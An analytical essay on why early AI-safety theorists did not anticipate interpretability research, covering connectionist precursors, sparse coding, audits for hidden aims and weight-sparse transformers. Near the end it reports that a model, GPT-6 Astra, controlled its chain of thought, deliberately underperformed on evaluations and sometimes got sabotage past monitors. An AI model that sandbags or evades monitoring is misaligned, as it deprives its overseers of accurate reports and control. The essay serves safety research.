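Yudkowsky imagined in 2001 that people might one day search a recording of an AI's thoughts, but he had in mind an AI whose goal system its makers had designed. It is easy to say that he and his contemporaries failed to foresee interpretability research. But that complaint combines three predictions they might have made:

- People might build AGI out of neural networks that nobody understands.
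- If they did, someone would have to work out what the finished networks had learned.
- Sparse dictionaries would make some of a network's contents readable.

The early theorists foresaw some of this. Yudkowsky warned in 2008 that people could build powerful AI without understanding it, and in 2013 Muehlhauser thought a clumsy assembly of machine learning algorithms was probably the easiest route to AGI. But nobody seems to have predicted what sparse dictionaries would achieve, including neural network researchers. It is unclear why people who feared an AI that nobody understood made so few plans for trying to understand it.

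### Two inventories of ideas

*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), finished in 2014 when Sotala worked at MIRI, reviewed proposals for dealing with dangerous AGI. Its closing table lists more than 20 ways to design or confine an AGI, including Asimov's laws of robotics, AGIs that police one another, goals that are easy to satisfy, and formal proof. No entry in the table is a method for finding out what a trained system has learned.

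Sotala and Yampolskiy were aware of the problem that reading trained networks would address. They mentioned a suggestion that an AGI built from neural networks might learn moral principles too complex for anyone to write down as rules. They also warned that an AGI trained by reward might behave well in tests even though the processes behind its behaviour were very different from a person's. That is a good reason to examine the processes, but it made them "very skeptical" of such training, and they preferred AGIs that learn human values by an explicit procedure. They called formal verification the only way to be highly confident that a system is safe.

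The checks the review lists for a confined AGI all rely on watching what it does. Its keepers might ask it questions they already know the answers to, leave a tempting resource where it is forbidden to go, or give several AGIs the same problem and compare their answers. In one proposal, people would verify an AGI slightly more capable than themselves, which would verify a more capable one, and so on. The chain depends on people understanding the first AGI, but the review gives no method for that.

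Sotala and Yampolskiy came closest to interpretability when they discussed uploads, which are human brains copied into computers. They pointed out that researchers could record all the relevant activity in an uploaded brain, at any level of detail, and instantly change any part of it. An AGI might even work out a person's goals directly from the upload, which would correct the AGI's mistakes. So they could imagine reading goals out of a neural network, provided it was a copy of a human brain. They assumed that an AGI programmed by traditional means would be easy for its engineers to modify, because otherwise the engineers could not manage it as a software project.

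The Future of Life Institute published *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* in 2015. Many people commented on it, including Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser. The survey considers a confined superintelligent AI whose goals people distrust. The AI might pretend to be harmless, so people would need enough insight into its thinking to notice when it first thinks of deceiving them. The survey suggests that this kind of transparency may matter even more than confinement. It recommends studying how well different AI designs lend themselves to "having their beliefs and goals read from the outside", and asks how well transparency holds up as systems grow.

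By 2015, then, people in this circle had raised the need to read an AI's goals as an open question, but had proposed no method. Their closest practical suggestion was a debugger that could safely inspect a program inside a sealed virtual machine. A debugger shows the current values of a program's variables, which in a trained network would be millions of unlabelled weights and activations.

### How near earlier researchers had come

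Network researchers had been doing something more useful than this since the 1980s. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) trained a small network on facts about two 12-person families, one English and one Italian, with family trees of the same shape. Given a person and a relationship, such as "Colin" and "aunt", the network had to name the relative. Each person had a separate input unit, so the input did not show who was English or who belonged to the same generation.

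The network had to represent all 24 people using a layer of only six units. After training, Hinton looked at the weights leading into those units. One unit mainly distinguished the English from the Italians, another encoded a person's generation, and a third encoded their branch of the family. The network had formed these categories because they helped it answer the questions.

*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) used the same example to show what its training procedure could do. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) describes the paper as arguably the first mechanistic interpretability study, because Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams inspected the network's weights and activations and compared what it had learned with how a person would expect to do the task. But only 144 weights connected the 24 people to the six units, few enough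 to fit in one diagram.

Researchers also knew that single units would often be unreadable. In a chapter on distributed representations, Hinton (1986) described networks in which a pattern across many units represents each thing, and each unit helps to represent many things. Such a unit is close to what Olah and colleagues called a polysemantic neuron in 2020. *Codebook Features* (2023) credits work of this period with the observation that a network can represent more concepts than it has units, but that this makes each unit harder to interpret. Researchers might therefore have to analyse a layer's activations as a whole.

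This differed from the modern idea of superposition, in which several features can be present together. In the earlier scheme, three on-or-off units can form eight patterns, enough to identify eight people, but only one at a time.

In *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* (1991), Elman analysed whole layers. He trained a network to predict the next word in sentences with nested clauses, then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to its activations. He used this to show that the network had encoded grammatical structure, so he was already looking for meaning in directions instead of single units. But principal components are perpendicular to one another, so a layer can't have more of them than it has dimensions, and they can't separate features in superposition.

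#### Machines extracted from networks

Other researchers tried to turn whole networks into programs. Giles and colleagues (1992) and Omlin and Giles (1996) extracted finite-state machines from networks. A finite-state machine is a simple program that is always in one of a fixed number of states and changes state as it reads symbols. Barez and colleagues count this work among the forerunners of today's circuit research.

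Suppose a network with two units has learned to accept strings of 0s and 1s that contain an even number of 1s. A researcher feeds it the string 1, 0, 1 and records both units' activations after each symbol. The figures are invented.

| Symbol read | Activations | State |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | (0.9, 0.2) | A |
| 1 | (0.1, 0.7) | B |
| 0 | (0.2, 0.8) | B |
| 1 | (0.8, 0.1) | A |

The researcher divides each unit's range at 0.5, which makes four boxes, and treats each box the network visits as a state. The network visits only two. More strings would confirm that a 1 always switches the state and a 0 always leaves it unchanged. The resulting machine tracks whether the number of 1s so far is even, and a person can see that it will be right for a string of any length.

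This was real reverse engineering of a trained network, but it had two weaknesses. First, the number of boxes doubles with each added unit. Two units give four boxes, 20 give about a million, and the 512 neurons in Bricken and colleagues' small language model would give more than 10¹⁵⁰. A network of that size might rarely return to the same box. Second, Omlin and Giles found that they could extract different machines from one network, all consistent with its training examples. Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem, since two training runs can produce different dictionaries.

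A larger group of researchers extracted "if … then" rules from networks that process each input once, without reading a sequence. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023) cites papers from a 1996 workshop on the subject. According to *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, rule extraction remained popular into the early 2000s, but larger networks needed more rules, eventually too many for people to follow.

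#### Sparse coding of images

The mathematics behind sparse autoencoders came from research on vision. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field looked for a set of small patterns, *φᵢ*, that could be added together to rebuild patches of natural photographs. Each patch used its own amounts, *aᵢ*:

- rebuilt patch = the sum, over all patterns, of *aᵢφᵢ*
- cost = squared reconstruction error + *λ* × the sum, over all patterns, of *S*(*aᵢ*)

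The penalty *S* rises with the size of *aᵢ*, so the loss is usually lowest when each patch uses only a few patterns. If *S*(*aᵢ*) is the size of *aᵢ* and every pattern has length 1, this is almost the loss that Anthropic used on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. Olshausen and Field's program learned short edges and stripes, each at a particular position and angle. These patterns resembled what individual cells in the visual cortex respond to, although the program had no information about the brain.

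Two changes would have turned this into a sparse autoencoder for studying networks. The first was to add an encoder that calculates the amounts in a single step, because Olshausen and Field's program had to search for the best amounts for each patch. Ng's sparse autoencoder had an encoder by 2011. The second was to replace the photographs with a trained network's activations, which researchers did with language models only in the early 2020s. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) notes that early mechanistic work on image classifiers had much in common with decades of visual neuroscience, so the two fields were close enough to share ideas.

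In 1996 there was little reason to look for simple parts in a network's activations instead of in photographs. Photographs obviously contain edges, so it made sense to look for a few simple parts in each patch, but nobody knew whether activations had parts of any kind.

### What Yudkowsky thought of neural networks

Someone who expects neural networks to fail has little reason to learn to read them, so Yudkowsky's opinion of them matters here. Readers have argued online about what that opinion was.

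His critics think he expected networks to lead nowhere. In a comment on his 2008 post about logical and connectionist AI, he wrote that he was "no fan of neurons". In another post from those years, he said that a standard trained network resembles a brain the way a voodoo doll resembles its victim. The critics say that nobody who saw the deep learning revolution coming would have written these things, and that he judged poorly which research would work.

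His defenders reply that he was attacking hype and bad arguments by analogy. They say he never denied that networks could work, and that his main objection was that nobody could understand them well enough to trust them with great power. They concede that he was wrong about the timing, as was almost everyone else. One defender recalled that even enthusiasts in 2008 had little to show beyond networks that recognised simple handwritten digits. Another thought the networks he criticised were too unlike modern ones for his remarks to count as a prediction about modern networks, but agreed that the episode was evidence against his sense of what would work.

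The critics have the better case on what he expected networks to achieve, but the defenders are right about why he thought them unsafe. In the 2008 post, he wrote approvingly of a robot that ran on a network of about 20 neurons, each with its own name and equation. The builders knew exactly how the network worked. He evidently did not object to networks that someone understood. In his chapter for the book on global catastrophes, he also counted neural networks among the techniques that had grown more powerful over the decades.

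It is hard to say when Yudkowsky changed his mind about neural networks. One person remembered a Facebook discussion from between 2014 and 2017 in which he accepted deep learning's success as evidence for neural networks but still doubted that they were the main route to AGI. Another had heard from a former MIRI employee that AlphaGo, a program built on neural networks that beat one of the world's best Go players, surprised Yudkowsky in 2016. Both accounts rely on memory. In 2023 he told a TED audience that AI smarter than humanity might be at most two breakthroughs away, each about as big as the invention of the transformer.

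The defenders' interpretation makes the puzzle harder, because if Yudkowsky thought that networks might become powerful and that their opacity was the main danger, he had a strong reason to want someone to work on it. Doubt about networks helps explain why few people in his circle worked on reading them before 2012, but it can't explain why Muehlhauser, who expected machine learning to lead to AGI, had only a few primitive methods to recommend in 2013.

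### Transparency as a choice of design

The early theorists mostly treated transparency as a reason to choose one kind of AI over another. That is why Yudkowsky rejected neural networks in 2008, and why he and Bostrom preferred decision trees and Bayesian networks. Even the 2015 survey's question about reading an AI's beliefs and goals is about which designs would allow it.

How readable a network is depends partly on the skill and tools of the people reading it. InceptionV1 became far more readable as Olah's team studied it, although its weights did not change. If transparency were a fixed property of a design, the sensible response to an opaque design would be to avoid it.

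This explanation has the most support in what people wrote at the time. It also accounts for the odd treatment of uploads in Sotala and Yampolskiy's review. Nobody can choose a more readable design for a human brain, so the only way to learn what is in it is to examine it. Neuroscientists had been doing this for decades, which made it natural to think of recording and analysing an uploaded brain.

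Muehlhauser is the clearest exception. In 2013 he suggested investing in ways to make opaque methods more transparent. The idea was therefore available at MIRI, but the technical agenda that Soares and Fallenstein wrote the following year focused on theory.

### A fast takeoff and a single builder

Yudkowsky expected an AI that might rewrite itself too quickly for people to keep up. If people needed three months to read one version and the AI produced a new one every week, it would be 13 versions further on by the time they finished, and what they had learned might no longer be true of it.

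However, the expectation of rapid self-improvement does not explain why Yudkowsky would ignore inspection altogether. If nobody can follow the later versions of the AI, the first one is the last chance to find a mistake, which is a reason to read it earlier. The flight recorder is also evidence that he thought inspection worthwhile despite the AI's speed.

This may explain why he would have had little interest in partial success. A tool that explains only some of an AI's answers, as attribution graphs do, could not show that the AI's goal had stayed exactly the same through every rewrite. Such a tool is much more useful to someone who expects AI to improve over years, with people training and testing each version before release. Developers in the 2020s have mostly worked this way.

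The Singularity Institute also had a Friendly AI project in 2001. People who plan to write an AI themselves can avoid any method they don't understand, so they don't need to decipher a network that someone else has trained. This explanation fits the 2001 design well but the 2013 strategy conversation badly, because by then MIRI was worrying about how to influence other people's AGI projects. Nobody can test whether the plan to build an AI kept Yudkowsky from thinking about interpretability in 2001, because he would probably have published the same design if the idea had simply not occurred to him.

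### Separate fields and small networks

People working on AGI safety seldom cited the 1990s research on extracting rules from networks, which was done for other purposes. Yudkowsky did not mention Hinton's and Elman's work in 2008, but the omission doesn't show whether he had not read it or thought he could learn nothing from such small networks.

Research groups often overlook one another. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that when the mechanistic study of vision networks began, the researchers interpreting language networks were mostly unaware of it, though the two groups had similar aims. If specialists who shared a subject could overlook one another, so could specialists and MIRI, a small institute outside the universities. But MIRI knew of some of the specialists' work, since its website mentioned both rule extraction and Ng's technique in 2013.

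Another possibility is that early networks contained nothing worth reading. Before AlexNet in 2012, most networks were too small to have features for floppy ears or car windows, let alone the Golden Gate Bridge. The absence of such features is a good explanation of why nobody predicted what researchers later found with sparse dictionaries.

The absence of large trained networks does not explain why so few people planned for reading them. Yudkowsky designed a flight recorder for an AI that did not exist either. Progress was still slow once large networks were available. AlexNet appeared 16 years after Olshausen and Field's paper, but another decade passed before researchers were using sparse autoencoders to read language models. Olah's team was still working mainly neuron by neuron in 2020. The people with the best access to trained networks were also slow to think of sparse dictionaries,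 so it would be unfair to single out the safety theorists for missing them.

### What a careful person could have predicted in 2005

Hinton's units, Elman's directions and Olshausen and Field's patterns seem to point to the sparse autoencoder only in hindsight. In 2005 they were three results among thousands, and nobody knew that large networks were coming.

A careful forecaster at that time could still have reasoned that human brains are networks that learn, so learning networks can produce general intelligence. Computers were also getting faster, and Yudkowsky himself believed that better hardware would let people build an AI with less understanding. If she gave a 20% chance that AGI would come from trained networks, and a 30% chance that people could learn to read such networks if it did, she would have put the chance that interpretability would be both needed and possible at 6%.

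Given these invented figures, she could reasonably have devoted most of her effort to designing readable goals, and the later success of neural networks would not show that she had reasoned badly. Ignoring a 6% chance entirely would be harder to defend, since she believed human survival might depend on it.

She could also have started useful experiments. Elhage and colleagues' 2022 demonstration of superposition with five features needed only ten weights and five biases, so a home computer could have run it in 2005. The experiment combines Hinton's observation that units represent things jointly with the sparsity that Olshausen and Field had studied. It would have given researchers a reason to look for more features than a layer has dimensions, well before they had large networks to search.

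Early theorists would probably have misjudged how size affects whether a network can be read. Hinton could read a network with six units in its key layer, but rule extraction had become unmanageable as networks grew. They would naturally have predicted that a network millions of times larger would be hopeless to read. They had no grounds to expect that a larger network, trained on more varied data, might form cleaner concepts, as Olah found when he compared InceptionV1 with AlexNet.

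## What is lost when goals are read and not designed

Even if researchers could read every feature in a large network, they would lack some of what the Friendly AI design promised. Its makers would have known the machine's goal before switching it on, because they had put it there, and they could have checked that it had no other. But nobody built that machine, and OpenCog's team tested explicit goals only in simple agents such as virtual dogs. The loss from reading goals out of trained networks is therefore relative to a plan that might not have worked.

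### Understanding comes afterwards

A programmer has to decide what a goal is before writing it into a graph, but the makers of a neural network can skip that step. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers only have to design the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Understanding the model becomes optional, because it works just as well if its makers run out of time or money to study it.

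Developers can still insist on examining a model before anyone uses it. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the safeguards for Astra and similar models include an alignment evaluation that can block even internal use. Such a check is only as good as its ability to catch a bad goal, and it comes too late to prevent any harm a model does during training. But a designed system would have needed checks too. The programmer of the ambulance graph, for example, knew its goal from the start and still had to learn about the flood.

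The makers of a trained network also cannot directly choose its goal. They choose the training data and how they score the model's answers, and the goal, if there is one, results from both. These choices clearly have some influence. OpenAI says Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because of improvements at every stage from the training data to the scoring. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as GPT-5.6 Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. This is evidence about Astra's behaviour, but it doesn't establish what Astra is aiming at.

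Researchers can also change a model after training. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) covers more than 200 papers on finding the parts of a language model responsible for a behaviour and altering them, for purposes ranging from safety to better performance in several languages. These methods give developers some control over a model's content, but only over the parts they have found.

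The two programmes differ less here than they seem to, because in both of them people teach the machine what they want. Yudkowsky did not intend to write out the content of Friendliness. Under external reference semantics, the AI would treat its current description of the goal as a best guess and learn the rest from its programmers. Those programmers would have had the advantage of knowing how the AI was supposed to use what they taught it, which the makers of a trained network also have to find out.

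### No single place for the goal

The ambulance network's preference for the quicker route depends on both of its units, and neither contains it alone. The output is −0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂, and neither unit is ever negative. Deleting h₁ makes the output always positive, so every ambulance takes the bridge, while deleting h₂ sends every ambulance onto the ring road. A search for "the goal unit" would therefore fail even though there are only two units to check.

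In a larger network, a goal might involve many units in several layers. Researchers might also find a feature for a concept, such as betrayal, and mistake it for a goal.

One way to tell the difference is to look at what a representation does. Sharkey and colleagues describe two approaches to studying a network. Researchers can break it into parts and work out what each part does, or they can start with a concept and look for the parts that match it. To apply the second approach to goals, researchers would need to say how a goal behaves inside a network. If a network chooses the ambulance's route, crew and hospital, changing its belief about the flood should mainly affect the route. Changing its aim from saving the patient to saving fuel should affect all three choices but leave its beliefs about the roads unchanged. If a representation passed many tests of this kind, there would be good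 reason to call it a goal, even if it was spread over thousands of units.

Nobody has yet shown that such a test works on an aim that arose by accident. The closest result is Anthropic's hidden-objective audit, in which researchers had planted the aim. OpenCog had a similar problem, because Goertzel and Pitt accepted that habits could amount to goals that weren't on any list. But a reader of OpenCog's AtomSpace at least knew which nodes the system used as its explicit goals, while a reader of a trained network doesn't have that starting point.

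### When a search finds nothing

A person who wants to know whether the ambulance graph has a second goal can look at all three nodes. In a large network, a search that finds no second goal may have missed one. Finding none is stronger evidence the more reliably the search detects second goals that do exist.

Suppose that 10% of models have a hidden aim, and that an audit finds 70% of those and never accuses an innocent model. These figures are invented, as are the others in this calculation. Out of 1,000 models, 100 have a hidden aim and the audit catches 70 of them. The other 930 models get a clean result, and 30 of those have a hidden aim. The chance that a model with a clean result has one is therefore 30 in 930, or 3.2%. If *p* is the share of models with a hidden aim and *d* is the detection rate:

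- chance of a hidden aim after a clean result = *p*(1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *pd*)

| Detection rate | Hidden aims missed in 1,000 models | Clean results | Chance of a hidden aim after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 990 | 9.1% |
| 40% | 60 | 960 | 6.3% |
| 70% | 30 | 930 | 3.2% |
| 90% | 10 | 910 | 1.1% |
| 99% | 1 | 901 | 0.1% |

The audit at 70% is well worth having because it cuts the risk by about two thirds. Whether 3.2% is low enough depends on what the model could do. If a company released 20 independent models, each with a clean result, there would be a 48% chance that at least one had a hidden aim.

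The detection rate is also uncertain. Suppose the auditors try their method on ten models with planted aims and find the aims in seven. Someone who started with no view of the rate would now estimate it at (7 + 1) ÷ (10 + 2), or 67%, which raises the probability of an undetected aim after a clean result to 3.6%. Because ten models is a small sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 89%, and the probability falls from 6.3% to 1.2% across that range.

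Testing more models would narrow the range only for planted aims, and aims that arise by accident may be harder to find. Suppose the auditors think their method is equally likely to find 70% of accidental aims or only 10%. The average is 40%, so a clean result leaves a 6.3% chance of a hidden aim, nearly twice the original figure.

This uncertainty also makes repeated audits less useful. If the rate were known to be 40% and each audit were independent, a second clean result would lower the chance from 6.3% to 3.8%. If the rate is either 70% or 10% and the auditors don't know which, the chance falls only to 4.8%. If the first audit missed an aim, the method is probably a poor one, and the second audit is likely to miss the aim too. In the worst case, the method can never detect the aims it misses, and repeating the audit won't help.

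Auditors would therefore do better to use several methods, as the successful teams in the hidden-objective audit did. The instability of sparse autoencoders is slightly useful here, because training a second dictionary gives auditors many new latents to search.

The first programme could have done better on this point only if its structures had stayed readable. A programmer could confirm that Yudkowsky's design had just one supergoal. But Yudkowsky expected the AI's concepts to be unreadable to humans, so the programmer could not have ruled out something unwanted in the concept of Friendliness.

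### Readings go out of date

Further training may make a correct reading wrong, even if the model's behaviour does not change. Suppose a supervisor has learned that h₁ in the ambulance network mainly tracks delay on the bridge, and has set an alarm to sound when it rises above 8. More training then halves both weights leading into h₁ and doubles the weight leading out of it, from −0.6 to −1.2. The network still makes the same choice on every call, but a delay that used to produce a value of 9 now produces 4.5, so the alarm does not sound.

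Developers can partly deal with this by controlling when it happens. A finished model's weights stay fixed until someone trains it again, and whoever does so can repeat the reading and compare the model before and after, which researchers call model diffing. Anthropic did something similar when it looked for latents in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had become more active late in training. But the comparison takes time and money for every new version, so there will be pressure to skip it when a change seems small. Activations also vary even when the weights are fixed, and a reading taken on short test prompts may not hold after a model has worked on one task for days.

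Yudkowsky set a much higher standard, that the AI's goal should survive thousands of rewrites unchanged. He gave reasons the AI would want to preserve its goal but had no method to ensure that it succeeded. Rules in Hyperon, OpenCog's successor, can rewrite one another, so a designed system may also drift from what its makers once read in it.

### Evidence instead of proof

An audit yields a probability, whereas the proof Yudkowsky hoped for in 2006 would leave no doubt as long as its assumptions were true. One assumption would be that its formal description of the world was accurate, and Goertzel and Pitt thought such a description would be very hard to supply. Someone would have to judge its accuracy from evidence, so even the most rigorous version of the design programme would rest partly on evidence.

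Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues revived the idea of proof in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They proposed a framework with three parts:

- A world model, which describes mathematically how the AI affects the world
- A safety specification, which describes mathematically what effects are acceptable
- A verifier, which produces a proof, open to checking by others, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model

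This would restore a form of design-time legibility, since people would have to understand the world model and the specification but not the AI's network. In one version, the AI proposes a plan and the verifier decides whether to allow it.

For the ambulance, the specification might be that the vehicle must not enter deep water. Suppose the verifier proves that, according to the world model, a plan has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking this rule. If there is a 1% chance that the world model leaves out something important, such as a river that floods, the overall chance of breaking the rule can only be guaranteed to be at most about 1%, and almost all of that risk comes from possible omissions that the proof doesn't cover. Someone would also have to check that the labels in the world model are accurate.

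Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks the difficulty cannot be overcome. He argues that nobody can prove what an AGI will do in the real world because nobody can encode the real world in a formal proof system, though he acknowledges that Dalrymple disagrees. His objection is strongest for an AGI that acts freely across many fields and weaker for narrow systems such as autopilots, whose surroundings engineers can already describe quite well.

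The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded work on this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme. No general-purpose AI is known to have a guarantee of this kind, so nobody can yet measure how much capability an AI would lose by having one. Some loss is likely, because an AI that may act only with a proof can't use even a good plan if the world model can't describe it.

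### A million meaningless names

Byrnes also doubts that a designed AGI would have been readable. The debate goes back to *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, a post by John Wentworth, another safety researcher. Wentworth uses a small diagram in which the season affects both rain and a garden sprinkler, and either can make the pavement wet. The diagram looks easy to interpret until meaningless strings replace the words, as in McDermott's test. He argues that finding out what an unlabelled node stands for is the same problem as finding out what a neuron stands for. He even suggests that people may be lucky that neural networks are winning, because nobody is tempted to think they already understand one.

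Byrnes agreed with the main point but thought the title went too far. Suppose one method solves a problem with five unlabelled numbers and a neural network needs 5,000. The first is clearly easier to understand. If the first method instead needs a trillion numbers and the network needs a quadrillion, the first may still be easier in some literal sense, but nobody can understand either.

Byrnes pressed this argument in 2024 against Johannes Mayer, who hoped to make AI safer by working out how intelligence functions and then writing it as a program. He asked Mayer to compare two image classifiers, a neural network with 100 million weights and a Python program with five million lines and a million meaningless variable names. Byrnes thought the program would be less inscrutable, but not by much.

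As a rough estimate, if a person could work out one name or weight a minute, a million names would take about eight working years, and 100 million weights would take more than 800. A team of 100 people could finish the names in about a month. So for an image classifier, Byrnes's program would have a considerable advantage. But an AGI might need a trillion names, which would take one person eight million years. A rate of one a minute is also far too high, because much of the difficulty lies in how the parts work together.

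Mayer's replies relied on features of programs that networks lack. It is easier to prove things about a program, and software could rewrite it in a clearer form without changing what it does. If the AI plans by searching through a tree of possible actions, its makers could limit how deep the search goes. If they understood how the AI builds its model of the world, they might be able to ensure that every such model has certain properties, even without reading it.

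Byrnes answered that clearer code would make the system less inscrutable, but still inscrutable, because the visual world is complicated and any accurate description of it will be too. He thought limiting the search would not help unless someone knew the depth at which dangerous plans appear, and a dangerous plan may be simpler than the one the makers wanted. He also did not think the format of an AI's knowledge would help with the most important distinctions, such as the difference between advising a person and manipulating them.

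Other people made better replies to Wentworth's post. One pointed out that researchers would count it as great progress to discover that a neural network was running a known inference method on a large Bayesian network, even if they still couldn't read most of the Bayesian network. Someone who builds the system that way knows this from the start. Another person gave examples of large, useful models that people can understand, including the Unity game engine and Pixar's software for simulating light. But people wrote those programs by hand, whereas an AGI has to learn most of what it knows, and the meaningless names would come from the learned part.

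Byrnes is persuasive about content but less so about structure. CogPrime supports him on content, since Goertzel expected most of its concept nodes to look like links leading to further links. But even if the makers of a designed AGI couldn't read its trillion beliefs, they might still have known which part stored beliefs, which part compared plans, and where the comparison got its values. In a trained network, researchers have to look for that structure as well as the content, and the structure may not exist.

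### What people gain by reading trained networks

Reverse-engineering methods apply to systems that people already use. Designing transparent AGI could only have made AI safe if its supporters had built the first AGI or persuaded those who did to adopt their design, and neither happened. Anyone with access to a model's activations can train a sparse autoencoder, whether or not the model's developers agree on how AI should be designed. Even an imperfect reading of a system with millions of users may prevent more harm than a transparent design that nobody has built.

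Reading also turns up structures that no designer had thought of. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, in which 9 + 5 = 2. A programmer would add the numbers and subtract 12 if the total exceeded 12. The network instead used a Fourier transform, which the researchers studying it recognised only in retrospect. In its simplest form, the method turns each number into an angle. On a clock, 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°, which add up to 420°, the same direction as 60°, or two o'clock.

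Both sides can use the example. Mayer cited it as proof that networks are harder to understand than programs, because the angles are harder to explain than the obvious one-line program. But nobody designing a program would have known to use the angles. On harder problems, such as predicting the shape of a protein, a network may represent facts that scientists haven't discovered, and Sharkey and colleagues hope that people can learn those facts by reading the network.

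Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer, in what is called a chain of thought. It resembles Yudkowsky's "poor man's flight recorder", and developers use it to monitor their models, but it has become less reliable. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past the monitors. OpenAI based these findings largely on tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and it found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text. But *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the system card as also reporting a decline on the company's standard evaluations. According to Fortune (2026), Astra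 uses looped transformers, which pass activations through the same layers repeatedly and so allow more computation between written words. Several safety experts feared that other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit alignment beyond the chain of thought.

### Networks designed to be easier to read

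Some researchers have tried to combine the two programmes by designing networks that are easier to read after training. The obstacle is usually performance. Olah, who wanted more deliberate design, admitted in 2019 that principled designs did much worse than ordinary machine learning combined with automated search.

His team at Anthropic made an early attempt. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, noted that people who study networks are also free to decide how to build them. They changed the activation function, the step that each neuron applies to its sum. Their version, SoLU, multiplies each value in a layer by its softmax, a share of 1 that is much larger for large values than for small ones:

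- SoLU(*x*) = *x* × softmax(*x*)
- (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0)
- (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25)

A feature with its own neuron passes through almost unchanged, while a feature spread over four neurons shrinks to a quarter of its size. This creates pressure during training to give each feature its own neuron.

SoLU raised the share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear explanation from 35% to 60%, in tests where the person did not know which kind of network each neuron came from. The gain was smaller in the largest models. On its own, SoLU also made a network perform like one 30% to 50% smaller. The team recovered the lost performance by adding a step that rescales the layer's values, but later suspected that this worked partly by letting spread-out features back in. Rescaling gives (0.2, 0, 0.2, 0) and (2, 0, 2, 0) the same result, so a feature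 that SoLU has shrunk can return to full strength. SoLU therefore made some features easier to read but probably made others harder.

The following year, Bricken and colleagues called this route "non-viable" for language models, because their neurons had kept several meanings even without superposition.

OpenAI later tried restricting the weights. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small language models on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each part of the network to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections for a person to trace.

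The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to match the one that opened a piece of text. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could without spoiling its performance. The circuits that remained were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The circuit for quotation marks had nine connections. One neuron detected a quotation mark, another distinguished single from double, and a later part of the network copied that information to the end of the text. When the researchers deleted only the few parts in such a circuit, performance on the task collapsed.

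By studying a model's circuit for nested lists, researchers predicted a mistake they had not yet seen. Python marks lists with square brackets, and a list inside another list needs two closing brackets. The model estimated the depth of nesting by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. To use invented numbers, two opening brackets in ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but in 50 tokens they give only 0.04. If the model needs at least 0.1 to recognise a nested list, it should fail on a long one. The real model did fail in this way, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The makers of a designed system were supposed to have this kind of knowledge, which let the researchers predict from the model's structure how it would behave in a case they had not tested.

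Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. If an ordinary model cost $100 million to train, its sparse equivalent would cost $10 billion to $100 billion. Gao and colleagues say such models are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". They explained three circuits in detail, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's work. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several units that also did other things.

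Making a sparse network larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant made it both more capable and easier to interpret. The team has not yet been able to sustain this beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that many of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which is far less common in ordinary models.

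Because sparse models can't match ordinary ones, Gao and colleagues also tried using them to help interpret ordinary models. They trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other type. Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary. To limit the computation needed, they suggest training a bridged model only on a narrow set of important tasks, such as those that involve deception or goal-seeking. Its makers would have to guess in advance which tasks could bring out a dangerous goal.
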